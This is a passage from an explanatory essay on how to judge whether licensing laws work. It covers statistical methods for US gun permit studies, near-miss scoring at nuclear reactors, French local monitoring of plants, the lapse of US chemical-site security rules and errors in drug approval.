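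That is good advice about chance error, and it casts some doubt on Siegel's estimate that gun homicide was 18.3 per cent lower under permit laws. His data included seven adopting states, and he modelled the logarithm of the homicide rate. In the simulation, difference-in-differences models of that kind gave false positives in 28 or 29 per cent of datasets with three adopting states, and in 18 per cent with fifteen, even after the best available adjustment. Siegel studied homicide rather than all gun deaths, and his corrections may have worked better than those in the simulation, but his interval only just excluded zero and is probably too narrow.

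The simulation is less helpful for judging whether a comparison is fair, because its states adopted laws at random, whereas real legislatures may act because homicide is high or voters' attitudes are changing. The preferred model also did best on one outcome, total gun deaths by state. Schell and colleagues expect it to do worse on figures that are less correlated from year to year, so a study of long-gun homicide in a Canadian province would need a new simulation.

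### Studies of a single state

*Suggestions for Estimating the Effects of State Gun Policies* (Schell, Smart and Morral, 2022) recommends treating any study with a single treated state as exploratory, with unknown statistical significance and unknown relevance to other states. This would apply to every synthetic control estimate for Connecticut, Missouri and Maryland.

Part of their objection concerns the placebo test, which compares the gap in the state that changed its law with the gaps in states that didn't. The comparison is informative only if the states are interchangeable, and Schell and colleagues think they usually aren't. Death rates in small states vary more from year to year, for example. Missouri has six million people, so if it is compared with much smaller states, their large chance gaps could hide a real effect. A chance rise in Missouri's death rate could also look like an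 effect of the repeal if the other states are unusually stable. Researchers can restrict the comparison to similar states, but using fewer states raises the smallest p-value the test can produce.

In *Statistical methods to estimate the impact of gun policy on gun violence*, Ben-Michael, Doucette and colleagues (2024) defend methods that include synthetic control. They want researchers to plan a study of a law as if it were an experiment, defining the law, the states, the start date and the outcome before estimating anything. They argue that the older regression models lack a clear design and often give biased results. Three of the five authors, Mitchell Doucette, Alexander McCourt and Elizabeth Stuart, also worked on the permit studies.

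They also point out a drawback of combining many states. Some American states issue a concealed-carry permit to anyone eligible and others require no permit, but researchers often treat both as one "right-to-carry" policy. This provides more data, but the result is an average over different laws, which is harder to interpret. A study of Connecticut alone estimates the effect of a specific law that other states could adopt.

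Another advantage of synthetic control is that it shows which places stand in for the missing counterfactual. Critics could object to Rhode Island because Rudolph and colleagues had to list it. A regression with 48 states also gives some states more influence than others, but readers rarely find out which.

The statistical defence is weaker. In *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, Lei and Sudijono (2024) note that formulas designed for large samples are fragile when only one place changes its law, whereas tests related to the placebo test provably limit false positives even in small samples. But such proofs assume that each place was equally likely to be the one that changed its law, which is close to the assumption that RAND's researchers doubt.

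The 2018 simulation didn't include synthetic controls, so it doesn't show that the method fails. But the method still suffers from low power, because one state's death rate is noisy and the estimates large enough to stand out will be too large on average. RAND's advice seems right about relevance to other states, because a study of one state can't show how much the effect varies between states. "Exploratory" also fairly describes Missouri's p-value of 1 in 10. It is a little harsh for Maryland's 1 in 39, although that result has other problems.

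### Bracketing Missouri's repeal

Hasegawa, Webster and Small (2019), in *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design to Address Concerns about History*, tried to rely less on any one comparison. Missouri repealed its handgun licensing law in 2007, just before a deep recession. If recessions increase homicide more in states where it is already common, a comparison with low-homicide states will overstate the repeal's harm, and a comparison with high-homicide states will understate it. Hasegawa and colleagues used one group of each kind.

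Suppose gun homicide before the repeal was 3 per 100,000 people in the low group, 5 in Missouri and 7 in the high group. (These numbers are invented.) After the repeal, it rises by 0.2 in the low group and 0.8 in the high group. Missouri started in between, so without the repeal its rate would have risen by something between 0.2 and 0.8. If it actually rose by 1.5, the repeal added between 0.7 and 1.3. In general,

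*smaller estimate ≤ true effect ≤ larger estimate*

where each estimate is an ordinary difference-in-differences using one of the two groups. A range that must contain the true effect if stated assumptions hold is called a *bound*.

The main assumption is that Missouri lies between the two groups on the hidden characteristics that make homicide higher in some places, such as concentrated urban poverty. Any change in the influence of these characteristics after the repeal must also go in the same direction across their whole range. Parallel trends are the special case in which their influence doesn't change, and then comparing Missouri with either group should give the same estimate apart from chance.

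Hasegawa and colleagues estimate that Missouri's repeal increased gun homicide by between 0.9 and 1.3 per 100,000 people, a rise of 17 to 27 per cent. In a state of six million, that is about 54 to 78 more killings a year. The 95 per cent interval runs from 11 to 35 per cent. The estimate is an increase whichever comparison group is used, so its direction does not depend on comparing Missouri with states that were too peaceful or too violent.

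The true effect could still fall outside the bracket for several reasons. The most serious is an event that affected only Missouri, such as a gang war in St Louis, because it wouldn't appear in the data for either comparison group. McCourt and colleagues estimated that homicides without guns rose by 18.1 per cent, which suggests that something like this may have happened. The 95 per cent interval allows for chance variation but not for a change in the state as a whole.

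The bracket also fails if the recession hit states in the middle hardest. In the invented example, if the recession raised homicide by 0.2 in the low group, 1.0 in Missouri and 0.8 in the high group, the true effect would be 0.5, outside the range of 0.7 to 1.3. Migration could also make the bracket fail, because the method assumes that the mix of people in each group stays the same.

Regression to the mean can also cause an error if a state ends up in the low group only because it had a few lucky years. Hasegawa and colleagues therefore propose choosing the groups using data from an earlier period that the analysis doesn't otherwise use.

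Splitting the years before the repeal into two periods partly checks the assumptions. If the model is right, the gap between the high group and Missouri and the gap between Missouri and the low group should both widen or both narrow from the first period to the second. Hasegawa and colleagues also ran a placebo study, which supported their conclusion. These checks make the Missouri result more credible than a single difference-in-differences, but they can't rule out a coincidence in one state after 2007.

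### Weaker assumptions and wider ranges

The economists Charles Manski and John Pepper developed a method that allows for such coincidences, which they used to study laws on carrying concealed guns. Instead of assuming that two places would have changed by the same amount, they assume that the changes would have differed by no more than a stated limit. They call this a *bounded-variation* assumption. For difference-in-differences, it gives

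*estimate − limit ≤ true effect ≤ estimate + limit*

Comparing Missouri's gunshot admissions with those of the nine states that kept their licences gives an ordinary estimate of 0.236 per 100,000 people. The range widens as the limit grows, as the table shows.

| Largest allowed difference between the changes | Effect of the repeal |
|---|---|
| 0 (parallel trends) | 0.236 |
| 0.1 | 0.136 to 0.336 |
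| 0.236 | 0 to 0.472 |
| 0.3 | −0.064 to 0.536 |
| No limit | anything up to 1.732 |

The last row follows because Missouri had 1.732 admissions per 100,000 after the repeal and couldn't have had fewer than zero without it. None of the ranges accounts for chance error, which would widen them.

The conclusion that the repeal did harm holds as long as Missouri would not have drifted away from the other states by more than 0.236. But in a typical year before the repeal, Missouri's admissions differed from those of its synthetic mix by 0.262, and anyone who allows for that much drift can't tell whether the repeal increased or reduced admissions. This is a strict standard, because an average over several years should vary less than a single year does. Still, the answer depends on a judgement about drift, and the usual estimate implicitly assumes there would have been none.

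An analyst can narrow the range again by also assuming that, without the repeal, Missouri's rate would have stayed within 0.1 of its earlier level. The rate actually rose by 0.195, so under that assumption the effect lies between 0.095 and 0.295. If the analyst also sets a limit of 0.1 on the comparison with other states, the effect lies between 0.136 and 0.295.

Manski and Pepper applied this approach to Virginia, Maryland and Illinois. Under some of their assumptions, they could not tell from the data whether the laws increased or reduced crime. Under others, the direction of the effect varied with the type of crime. This explains how two competent researchers could analyse the same records and disagree.

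This approach conflicts somewhat with RAND's. Schell and colleagues want researchers to find the best model and discard the rest, while Manski and Pepper want to see results under many assumptions. Both are reasonable because they address different errors. Analysts can use simulations of imaginary laws to test whether a standard error is too small, but no simulation can establish how much Missouri would have changed without the repeal.

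### Probabilities instead of pass or fail

Schell and colleagues compared significance tests in a simulation, then recommended that researchers consider *Bayesian* methods instead. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a statement of which effects are plausible before anyone looks at the data. It combines the prior with the data to give a probability for each possible effect.

Take a prior centred on no effect, with about two-thirds of laws changing gun deaths by less than 4 per cent either way. A study then estimates a 10 per cent fall, with a standard error of 4.6. For bell-shaped distributions centred on zero, the combined estimate is

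*study's estimate × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + standard error²)*

*−10 × 16 ÷ (16 + 21) ≈ −4.3*

The prior pulls the estimate towards zero, which counteracts the exaggeration in noisy studies. The table compares this study with another that has the same standard error but estimated a 6 per cent fall.

| Study's estimate | Usual verdict | Bayesian estimate | Probability that the law reduces deaths |
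|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | significant | −4.3% | 92% |
| −6% | not significant | −2.6% | 80% |

The two studies provide fairly similar evidence that the law helps, but the usual test makes them look contradictory. A legislator considering a cheap law might well act on an 80 per cent probability that it helps.

The result depends on the prior. An analyst who thought effects of 10 per cent were typical would estimate an 8.3 per cent fall from the first study, with a 98 per cent probability of a benefit. One who thought 1 per cent was typical would estimate a 0.5 per cent fall, with a 68 per cent probability. When the data are weak, the result mostly reflects the prior. Schell and colleagues accept this, and see little value in analysing a state law by any method until at least three states have adopted it. A Bayesian analysis at least makes the prior public, so critics can substitute their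 own. But it doesn't protect against an unfair comparison, so if Missouri had a gang war in 2008, the probability will be wrong too.

RAND's researchers later followed their own advice in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024), which estimated the effects of six kinds of gun law on deaths from 1979 to 2019. They estimate that laws to keep guns away from children reduce gun deaths by 6 per cent, with an 80 per cent probability that the true figure is between 2 and 9 per cent. Stand-your-ground laws, which let people use deadly force in public without first trying to retreat, seem to increase gun homicide by 6 per cent. The 80 per cent interval for that estimate is 0 to 13 per cent, which implies about a 90 per cent probability of some increase. Both intervals are about a third narrower than the usual 95 per cent intervals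 would be.

The clearest result was for all six kinds of law together. Moving from the most permissive combination to the most restrictive one was associated with 20 per cent fewer gun deaths (80 per cent interval from 10 to 28 per cent), with a 99 per cent probability of some reduction. The combined estimate is more certain than the separate ones because states often pass related laws within a few years of each other, as RAND points out in its essay on joint effects, and this makes the laws' joint effect easier to estimate than their separate effects. Permit laws were not among the six, so the study gives no estimate of what licensing would add.

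### RAND's ratings of permit laws

RAND has summarised the research in five editions of *The Science of Gun Policy*. It rates the evidence for each effect, from weakest to strongest, as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive. RAND's *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* (2020) defines evidence as "limited" if at least one sound study found a significant effect and no study with equal or better methods contradicted it.

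The first edition, by Morral, Ramchand and colleagues (2018), covered 67 studies. Morral told New Hampshire Public Radio that they found no evidence for most of the effects they looked for. They had no clear evidence that any gun law affected mass shootings. The evidence had grown by the second edition. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information for Policy Decisions* (2020) reported supportive evidence that gun laws affect at least some outcomes, including injuries and deaths, but much weaker evidence about others, such as defensive gun use.

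By the third edition, background checks on private sales had a higher rating for homicide than permit laws have now. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows and Supports Laws Intended to Restrict Child Access to Guns* (2023) reported moderate evidence that these checks reduce total homicides. Siegel, by contrast, found a clear reduction for permits and none for point-of-sale checks. Governing reported that, for mass shootings, only bans on high-capacity magazines had even limited evidence.

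Permit laws joined them in the fourth edition. The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence, reported that RAND now saw limited evidence that licensing and permit requirements reduce mass shootings. According to a summary from Palo Alto University, Siegel and colleagues examined mass public shootings from 1976 to 2018 and concluded that permit laws may make them less frequent, while limits on magazines may make them less deadly. These events are so rare that only a very large effect would show up reliably, so the risk that a reported effect is exaggerated is high.

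The final edition came out in January 2026 and covers 207 studies. RAND says it gives "increased confidence" that permit laws may reduce both total and firearm homicides. We Are The Mighty, an American military website, reports that the rating for both is "limited", which is one step above inconclusive.

Rosanna Smart, who led the reviews, told The Trace that weak evidence doesn't mean a law is ineffective or not worth trying. The low power of these studies supports her point, because a useful law could easily remain at "inconclusive" for decades. But it also weakens the positive ratings, since a law needs a significant result to be rated "limited", and significant results are most likely to be exaggerated. In 2022, Schell and colleagues highlighted evidence that many results from even the best gun-policy studies came from methods that find effects too often. New studies of the same few states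 would do little to fix this. RAND's researchers suggested waiting for about 20 adopting states before testing for an effect, but Siegel found that only seven states had introduced permits for all guns over 47 years.

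## Near misses, inspections and risk models in place of the rare outcome

Researchers who study gun permits have thousands of deaths a year to analyse and still struggle to get clear answers. The authorities that license nuclear reactors have almost no disasters to count, so they count *precursors*, which are more common. A precursor is a near miss or fault that could have led to the rare harm but did not, such as a backup generator that breaks down when nobody needs it.

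### What halving the near misses would prove

The idea rests on a simple product:

*disaster rate = precursor rate × chance that a precursor becomes a disaster*

Suppose 50 hire boats capsize each year in the fictional boating country, and 1 capsize in 1,000 leads to a mass drowning, so that a mass drowning happens on average once every 20 years. To have a good chance of detecting that a rate has halved, officials need to wait until the old rate would have produced about 19.4 events. That takes 388 years for mass drownings and less than five months for capsizes.

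A count of capsizes reveals only the first number in the product, though, and the licensing law may change the other one too:

| | Capsizes a year | Chance that a capsize becomes a mass drowning | Mass drownings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | one in 20 years |
| After, same chance | 25 | 1 in 1,000 | one in 40 years |
| After, chance doubles | 25 | 1 in 500 | one in 20 years |
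| After, chance quadruples | 25 | 1 in 250 | one in 10 years |

The last two rows are more plausible than they look. If the paperwork drives out the owners of small boats, their customers may crowd into 60-seat launches, which capsize less often but with far more people aboard. The count can also miss a benefit, because life jackets don't prevent capsizes but can stop one from becoming a mass drowning.

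Minor incidents can be a misleading proxy for severe ones, because the two sometimes move in opposite directions. According to figures from Lytx, a company that monitors commercial vehicles, the rate of low-severity incidents among its customers rose by 16 per cent in 2025, while severe crashes per mile fell by 4 per cent (Carrier Management, 2026).

### How engineers estimate a risk that nobody has observed

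Engineers can estimate the chance that a precursor becomes a disaster by breaking that chance into parts. A reactor's fuel stays hot enough to melt even after shutdown, so pumps have to keep water moving over it. A *probabilistic risk model* starts with an initiating event, such as a storm that cuts the plant off from the grid. An *event tree* then follows each possible sequence of backup equipment working or failing, until the fuel is either safe or damaged. For each piece of equipment, a *fault tree* sets out the smaller faults that could disable it. Such a fault can be as small as a faulty controller on a ventilation damper, as at the Catawba plant in South Carolina in 2024, or a gasket, as at FitzPatrick in New York.

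Take an invented plant that loses grid power once in 30 years. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails 1 time in 50, and a steam-driven pump that fails 1 time in 20. The fuel melts only if all three fail:

*1/30 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1 in 1.5 million a year*

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the failures are independent. If a flood or a bad batch of fuel also disables both generators at once 1 time in 1,000, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0004 to 0.0014, and the accident rate more than triples to about 1 in 430,000. In 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan.

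Real risk models contain thousands of probabilities. Bonev, an economist who studies French reactors, points out in a talk that analysts take these probabilities from experience and imagined scenarios and combine them into one total, and that the complexity of combining them creates a series of weak points.

These models appeal to evaluators of licensing regimes because they can produce a figure for Y(0), the outcome without the rule. If the licence requires a second generator, the analyst removes it from the model and recalculates. The invented plant's accident rate then rises to about 1 in 29,000 a year, so the second generator seems to cut the risk by a factor of 15. The effect of the licence could be much smaller, because the owner of a reactor worth billions might have bought a second generator anyway.

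### Scoring near misses at American reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has used risk models to score real events since 1979. Its analysts treat whatever failed as failed, assume everything else has its usual reliability, and calculate how likely the event was to end with damage to the reactor core. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* uses two scores. For an event at a running plant, such as losing grid power, the score is the *conditional core damage probability*. At the invented plant, this is 0.0014 × 1/20, or 7 in 100,000. If one generator is already dismantled when the storm hits, it is about 1 in 1,000.

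For a fault that someone finds before it matters, the score is the *increase in core damage probability*:

*score = (accident rate with the fault − normal accident rate) × time the fault lasted*

In 2024 a generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania was out of order for 96 days. At the invented plant, 96 days with one broken generator would score about 9 in a million, and four hours would score less than 2 in 100 million.

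A fault counts as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million. An initiating event must usually score higher, because it has to be at least as dangerous as a permanent loss of the plant's normal cooling. That threshold differs from plant to plant, so an event at one plant can count while a higher-scoring event at another does not. A transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana scored 6 in a million in March 2024 and did not count, because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million. A loss of grid power at the South Texas plant that July counted with a score of 4 in a million.

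The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes the NRC's review of 165 event reports for that year. Analysts screened out 141 and found nine precursors among the rest. A tenth came from an inspection finding at Waterford, where a generator had failed a test and the operator had filed no event report. A generator at Susquehanna counts twice, once for each of the plant's two reactors.

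There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Neither the total nor any group of precursors showed a statistically significant increase, and Hunter concludes that the NRC's oversight and licensing "remain effective". The data can't support that conclusion, because every reactor held a licence throughout and there are no unlicensed reactors to compare them with. Owners also have a financial reason to avoid breakdowns, since an idle reactor earns nothing.

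The lack of a statistically significant increase is also weak evidence that nothing increased. With about seven precursors a year, the test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase only if the underlying rate nearly tripled over the decade. Generator failures, for example, caused 16 precursors in the last three years, matching the highest three-year total on record, yet the official finding for this group is "no trend".

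The precursors also vary widely in severity. Two of the 74, both losses of grid power, account for about 65 per cent of the total risk. If operators had prevented half of the other 72, the count would have fallen by 49 per cent but the risk by less than 18 per cent. The NRC therefore also publishes an index that adds up the scores. The index is a better stand-in for accidents than a count, but it brings back the problem of small numbers, because with so much of the total in two events it is about as erratic as a count of five.

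The scores also depend partly on luck. In May 2024 an operator at Watts Bar in Tennessee mistakenly closed a valve on one of a reactor's two heat-removal systems while the other was out for maintenance. For four minutes neither system was available. The NRC rated the mistake as having very low safety significance, mainly because it was so brief. That rating is a fair measure of the danger on the day, but a weaker measure of how carefully the plant is run, since the same mistake could have lasted much longer.

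### Modelled accident rates and real accidents

These scores depend on the accuracy of the models behind them, which can be tested by comparing the models' accident rates with history. In 1975 the American government's Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Later models of individual American reactors often gave lower rates, some around once in 100,000 years. The world's power reactors have now run for a combined 20,000 years or so, and in that time three accidents destroyed much of a reactor core: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima.

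If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, we would expect one accident by now, and the chance of three or more would be 8 per cent, which is low but not remarkable. If the rate were 1 in 100,000, that chance would be about 1 in 900. The record therefore makes 1 in 100,000 hard to believe as an average for the world's reactors, but it doesn't refute the 1975 estimate.

People who make this comparison disagree first of all about what to count:

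| What counts | Number | Rate per year of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Major accidents | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors, since three melted at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Major accidents and four smaller meltdowns | 7 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Major accidents outside the Soviet design | 2 | about 1 in 10,000 |

The three reactors at Fukushima melted down because of one tsunami, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence, even though counting reactors seems natural for a rate per reactor. The smaller meltdowns include one at Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux in France in 1980 and one at an experimental reactor at Lucens in Switzerland in 1969. An analyst interested in modern power stations might reasonably leave out Lucens.

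Defenders of the models object that the historical accident rate combines very different reactors. No American power reactor shares Chernobyl's design, and operators everywhere changed their equipment and training after each accident. A model describes one plant as it is today, while the historical rate averages over plants that no longer exist. The objection is sound but easy to take too far. Every accident has some special feature, and excluding each one because its cause has since been fixed would leave a rate of zero.

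Critics of the models reply that the low figures often cover only faults that start inside the plant. Adding earthquakes, floods and fires can raise a plant's total considerably, and the models usually leave out sabotage. The NRC's precursor count also excludes security, so its 2024 count omitted a significant security finding at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. Unlike a model, the historical record can include accidents from hazards that nobody had thought of.

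American experience alone can't settle the matter. US reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown, which by the rule of three excludes only rates above 1 in 1,500 reactor-years. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, describe two ways to deal with the shortage of accidents. Some researchers add accidents at nuclear fuel factories, which gives them more data but about a somewhat different hazard. Others use Bayesian methods to combine the few real accidents with the models' estimates, so their answer depends on how much they trust the models to begin with.

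For judging a licensing law, the ratio between two modelled rates is probably more reliable than either rate alone, because some errors affect both equally and cancel out. If the model overstates how often storms cut grid power, the second generator still reduces the modelled risk by a factor of 15. Errors about shared causes don't cancel, so if floods disable both generators ten times as often as the analyst thinks, the second generator reduces the risk by much less.

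### More faults or more honest reports

An authority hears about a small fault only if someone notices it and decides to report it:

*reports = faults × share noticed × share of those reported*

Suppose a new licensing law reduces the faults at a plant from 100 to 80 a year and raises the share reported to the authority from 40 to 70 per cent. Reported faults rise from 40 to 56 a year, so the plant's official record looks worse even though the plant has become safer.

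Bizet and colleagues tried to separate these effects in France, where one company runs all 58 reactors and plant managers must report any event that meets the safety authority's criteria. Their data cover 50 of the reactors, each of which reports about 13 events a year. Since 2006 the law has required a local commission of elected officials, environmentalists, plant workers and qualified residents to monitor each plant. The law sets no minimum budget, so some commissions get about €5,000 a year and can barely hold their two meetings, while others get more than €190,000 and can hire independent experts.

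Reactors whose commissions had more than €100,000 a year reported 10.6 events on average, compared with 13.5 where the budget was under €50,000. This could mean that larger budgets improve safety, but local politicians may also set the budget in response to what the plant reports. Bizet and colleagues therefore looked for budget changes that had nothing to do with the plant. The commissions get much of their money from the local *département*, which forecasts its revenue for the coming year. Errors in those forecasts affected commissions' budgets two years later, and there is no obvious reason why they would affect a reactor.

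With this correction the result reversed. Reports rose by 1 per cent for every extra €1,000 to €2,300 of budget, depending on whether the equation allowed for permanent differences between reactors. To find out whether the reactors had become more dangerous or the managers more open, Bizet and colleagues looked at events that managers cannot hide, such as automatic shutdowns, which stop a reactor's electricity output at once. Neither automatic shutdowns nor the electricity lost to breakdowns changed significantly with the budget. The researchers concluded that monitoring made managers more honest without making the plants measurably safer.

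The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. It comes from 234 yearly reactor records, and the rise in reports is only marginally significant once the equation allows for permanent differences between reactors. A second kind of event that is hard to hide, the unplanned use of emergency safeguard systems, did fall significantly, by 0.028 a year per €1,000. Bizet and colleagues call this effect small, but a reactor has only about 0.2 such events a year, so that is a 13 per cent fall. If the estimate is taken literally, another €8,000 would eliminate these events. That is hard to believe, and suggests that the method works poorly for such rare events.

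A later version gives more reason to trust the main finding. In *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, Bizet, Bonev and Leveque (2020) used records going back to 1978 and again found a significant rise in compliance with the reporting rules, with little or no direct effect on safety.

The theory behind the study helps explain why report counts are hard to interpret. If the authority punishes managers for the faults they report, they will prevent more faults but also hide more, so reports fall for both reasons and the improvement looks larger than it is. If it punishes them for hiding faults, they will prevent more and hide fewer, and the number of reports could rise or fall. A new licensing law often does both at once. An evaluator is better off counting events that nobody can hide, such as automatic reactor shutdowns, although there are fewer of them. French reactors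 have less than one automatic shutdown a year for every 13 reports.

### Chemical plants before and after July 2023

Nuclear regulators at least have decades of recorded faults. The United States tried to reduce an even rarer harm, a terrorist attack using dangerous industrial chemicals, through the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. From 2007, any site that held more than a set amount of certain chemicals had to report them through an online survey, which amounted to registration. Officials placed the most dangerous sites, about 3,200 by 2023, under something close to licensing. These sites had to get a security plan approved, vet their staff and accept inspections.

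Nobody could judge the programme by counting attacks, so the Department of Homeland Security had to find a substitute. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised its attempts for years. Risk in this field is usually a combination of threat, vulnerability and consequences. GAO (2018) recalls finding five years earlier that the department treated every site as equally vulnerable, whatever its location or security, so a new fence could not reduce a site's measured risk. Chemical Facility Security News (2015) reports a further complaint that the department's performance metric did not reflect security measures that sites had put in place and inspectors had checked.

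The department then began scoring each site's security plan at first submission and again on approval. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) objected that the scores still did not measure how much less vulnerable a site became once inspectors had verified the work. The department replied that vulnerability is hard to quantify. GAO eventually accepted the scores as good enough, after officials explained in May 2021 that they updated a score whenever they approved a changed plan, including changes that followed an inspection.

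HSToday reports a claim that security at regulated sites had improved by nearly 60 per cent. If that figure comes from plan scores, it doesn't mean that risk fell by 60 per cent. A site can earn points for cameras, guards and locks and still have one broken stretch of fence that a thief could get through. Comparing a site's first plan with its approved one also credits the programme with improvements the owner would have made anyway.

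Congress then let the programme lapse, more or less by accident. Axios (2023) reports that the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the legal authority expired in July 2023. Paul's case was partly about the counterfactual. ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024) quotes him asking how things had worked before the government got involved, and answering that companies had to insure their plants. Insurers have a reason to demand good security, but they and the companies would have too little reason to prevent the worst cases, because a toxic cloud over a city could cause far more damage than they could ever pay for.

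The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that ran the programme, declared its effectiveness "not up for debate" and cited the House vote. The vote shows only that the programme was popular. CISA gave more useful evidence when it listed the work it could no longer do. Murray (2023), in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, wrote four months into the lapse that CISA had been carrying out 160 inspections a month and finding security gaps in more than a third of them. It had also been checking 9,000 names a month against the terrorist watchlist, so about 36,000 people had since gone unchecked.

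Murray adds that the checks had identified more than ten people with possible terrorist ties over the years, and that CISA would therefore "likely" have found another during those four months. The figures don't quite support "likely". Ten people in about eight years averages 0.4 in four months, which gives a 34 per cent chance of finding at least one. Basing the estimate on the roughly 500,000 people under vetting when the programme ended, instead of the time it had run, raises the chance to about 51 per cent. A watchlist match is also only a precursor, and nobody knows how many of the ten, if any, would have attacked a plant.

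The lapse has revealed very little about whether the programme prevented attacks, although it resembles a natural experiment. If ending the programme doubled the risk from one attack in 100 years to one in 50, the chance of three years without an attack would fall only from 97 to 94 per cent. The lapse also did not return the industry to its state before 2007, because the fences and cameras were still there. At least 550 of the regulated sites, about 16 per cent, were also subject to other federal programmes, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (2021).

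When the chemical programme ended, the substitute measures ended too, because the data came from the programme's own inspections and surveys. After Canada abolished its long-gun registry, by contrast, the police went on recording homicides, so researchers could at least compare deaths before and after. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that CISA can no longer collect the information it needs to identify high-risk sites and has never assessed how ending the programme affected security. GAO's auditors asked for the old inspection data, but CISA no longer kept them in a form the auditors could readily review.

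Any comparison that starts now would also have to account for the cut in CISA's chemical security staff, from 214 in the 2024 financial year to 52 in 2025, which reduced the voluntary help that had partly replaced the programme. CISA officials and company representatives told GAO that losing the watchlist checks was the biggest problem. GAO recommended a voluntary version, but CISA disagreed. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reports that Congress still had not revived the programme by late 2026.

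### What licence and inspection records can show

A licensing authority produces records even when no disaster occurs, and evaluators often rely on them. The number of refusals is ambiguous evidence that a regime keeps dangerous applicants out, even though it looks like the most direct. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants are dangerous, and officials refuse 8 of them but also wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the rest. They will refuse about 58 applicants, of whom only 14 per cent are dangerous. A low number of refusals is just as ambiguous, because officials may be approving everyone or the worst applicants may have stayed away.

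Some refusals reflect paperwork mistakes rather than danger. Between October 2016 and February 2018, officials in the chemical programme rejected 1,956 survey submissions. According to GAO, most of these contained common reporting errors, such as the wrong flammability rating, and the sites only had to resubmit them.

Withdrawals from a regime can mean that it reduced the danger or that the danger moved elsewhere. The number of high-risk chemical sites fell from 3,539 in January 2018 to about 3,200 in 2023. Some owners may have switched to safer chemicals, which would be a success. Others may have split their stock between two warehouses to stay below the threshold, or closed because business was bad. An evaluator would need to trace the chemicals to learn why sites left.

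Licence conditions show what the holder has agreed to do. Before crediting licensing with an effect, an evaluator needs to know that the holder does it and would not have done it otherwise. Self-reported information is weak evidence of either. When GAO recalculated the danger zones reported by a random sample of 475 chemical sites, it estimated that about 4,200 sites with toxic chemicals had reported theirs incorrectly (95 per cent interval from 2,798 to 5,822). GAO could calculate that interval because its sample was random, which an authority that checks only suspicious forms cannot do.

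*Inspection findings* come closer to what happens on site, but people can interpret the same figure in opposite ways. Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards' expiry means rules will not be enforced* reports that about 35 per cent of compliance inspections found deficiencies. Supporters of the programme took this as proof that sites needed inspectors. A critic could answer that after 15 years of regulation, a third of the inspected sites still weren't following the rules. Both could be right, and the figure doesn't measure how many deficiencies there would have been without the programme.

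Findings also depend on the inspector. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that the NRC tends to send less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. In an earlier version, they reported that these plants have more safety incidents and staff who are less well trained for emergencies. Doubling an inspector's experience raised training scores by 0.3 percentage points. Like the French study, this compares stronger and weaker oversight among plants that all have licences. Evaluators can use such comparisons even when a licensing law covers a whole country, but the comparisons measure the effect of better inspection, which may differ greatly from the effect of the law itself.

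Inspectors often record how far an operator was at fault rather than how dangerous an event was. In 2023 a generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. The NRC at first expected to issue a significant finding against the operator, then decided that the operator had committed only a minor violation, unrelated to the failure. Its analysts still scored the risk from the failure at 10 in a million for one reactor and 5 in a million for the other. Significant inspection findings account for 51 per cent of the precursors of the past decade, so an evaluator who used only those findings would have missed about half of the precursors.

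Overall ratings are even less informative. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 90 of the 95 American reactors were in the NRC's top performance category for 2025, and the other five were in the next one down. With almost every reactor already in the top category, the ratings can't show much improvement, and they may not show a modest decline either.

The latest figures may also be incomplete. The NRC must report to Congress each year on serious incidents involving radioactive materials, including those in hospitals. One at a medical imaging company in Massachusetts happened in the 2024 financial year, but nobody recognised that it might qualify until January 2026. A review that counted such incidents soon after a rule changed would tend to find a fall in the most recent year, only because some reports had not yet come in.

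## Counting the projects that licensing stops or delays

Researchers have to estimate how many useful projects licensing discourages, because these projects, unlike near misses at a reactor, usually leave no records.

### Two ways to be wrong

When an authority must approve products before anyone can sell them, it can mistakenly allow a harmful product or block a useful one.

| | Useful product | Harmful product |
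|---|---|---|
| Authority allows it | Correct. Patients recover, and doctors can see it | **Error.** Injured patients, lawsuits, press reports |
| Authority refuses it, delays it or puts off its developer | **Error.** Patients stay ill, and nobody connects this with the decision | Correct, but usually leaves no evidence |

Patients who miss out on a useful drug die of the disease they already had, so their deaths look like nobody's fault.

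The bottom-right cell is almost as hard to observe. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses American medicines, delayed approval of the sedative thalidomide because its maker had not tested it properly. We know she was right because other countries allowed the drug, and thousands of women who took it had babies with deformed limbs. If every country had refused it, people might now think that licensing had kept a harmless sedative off the market.

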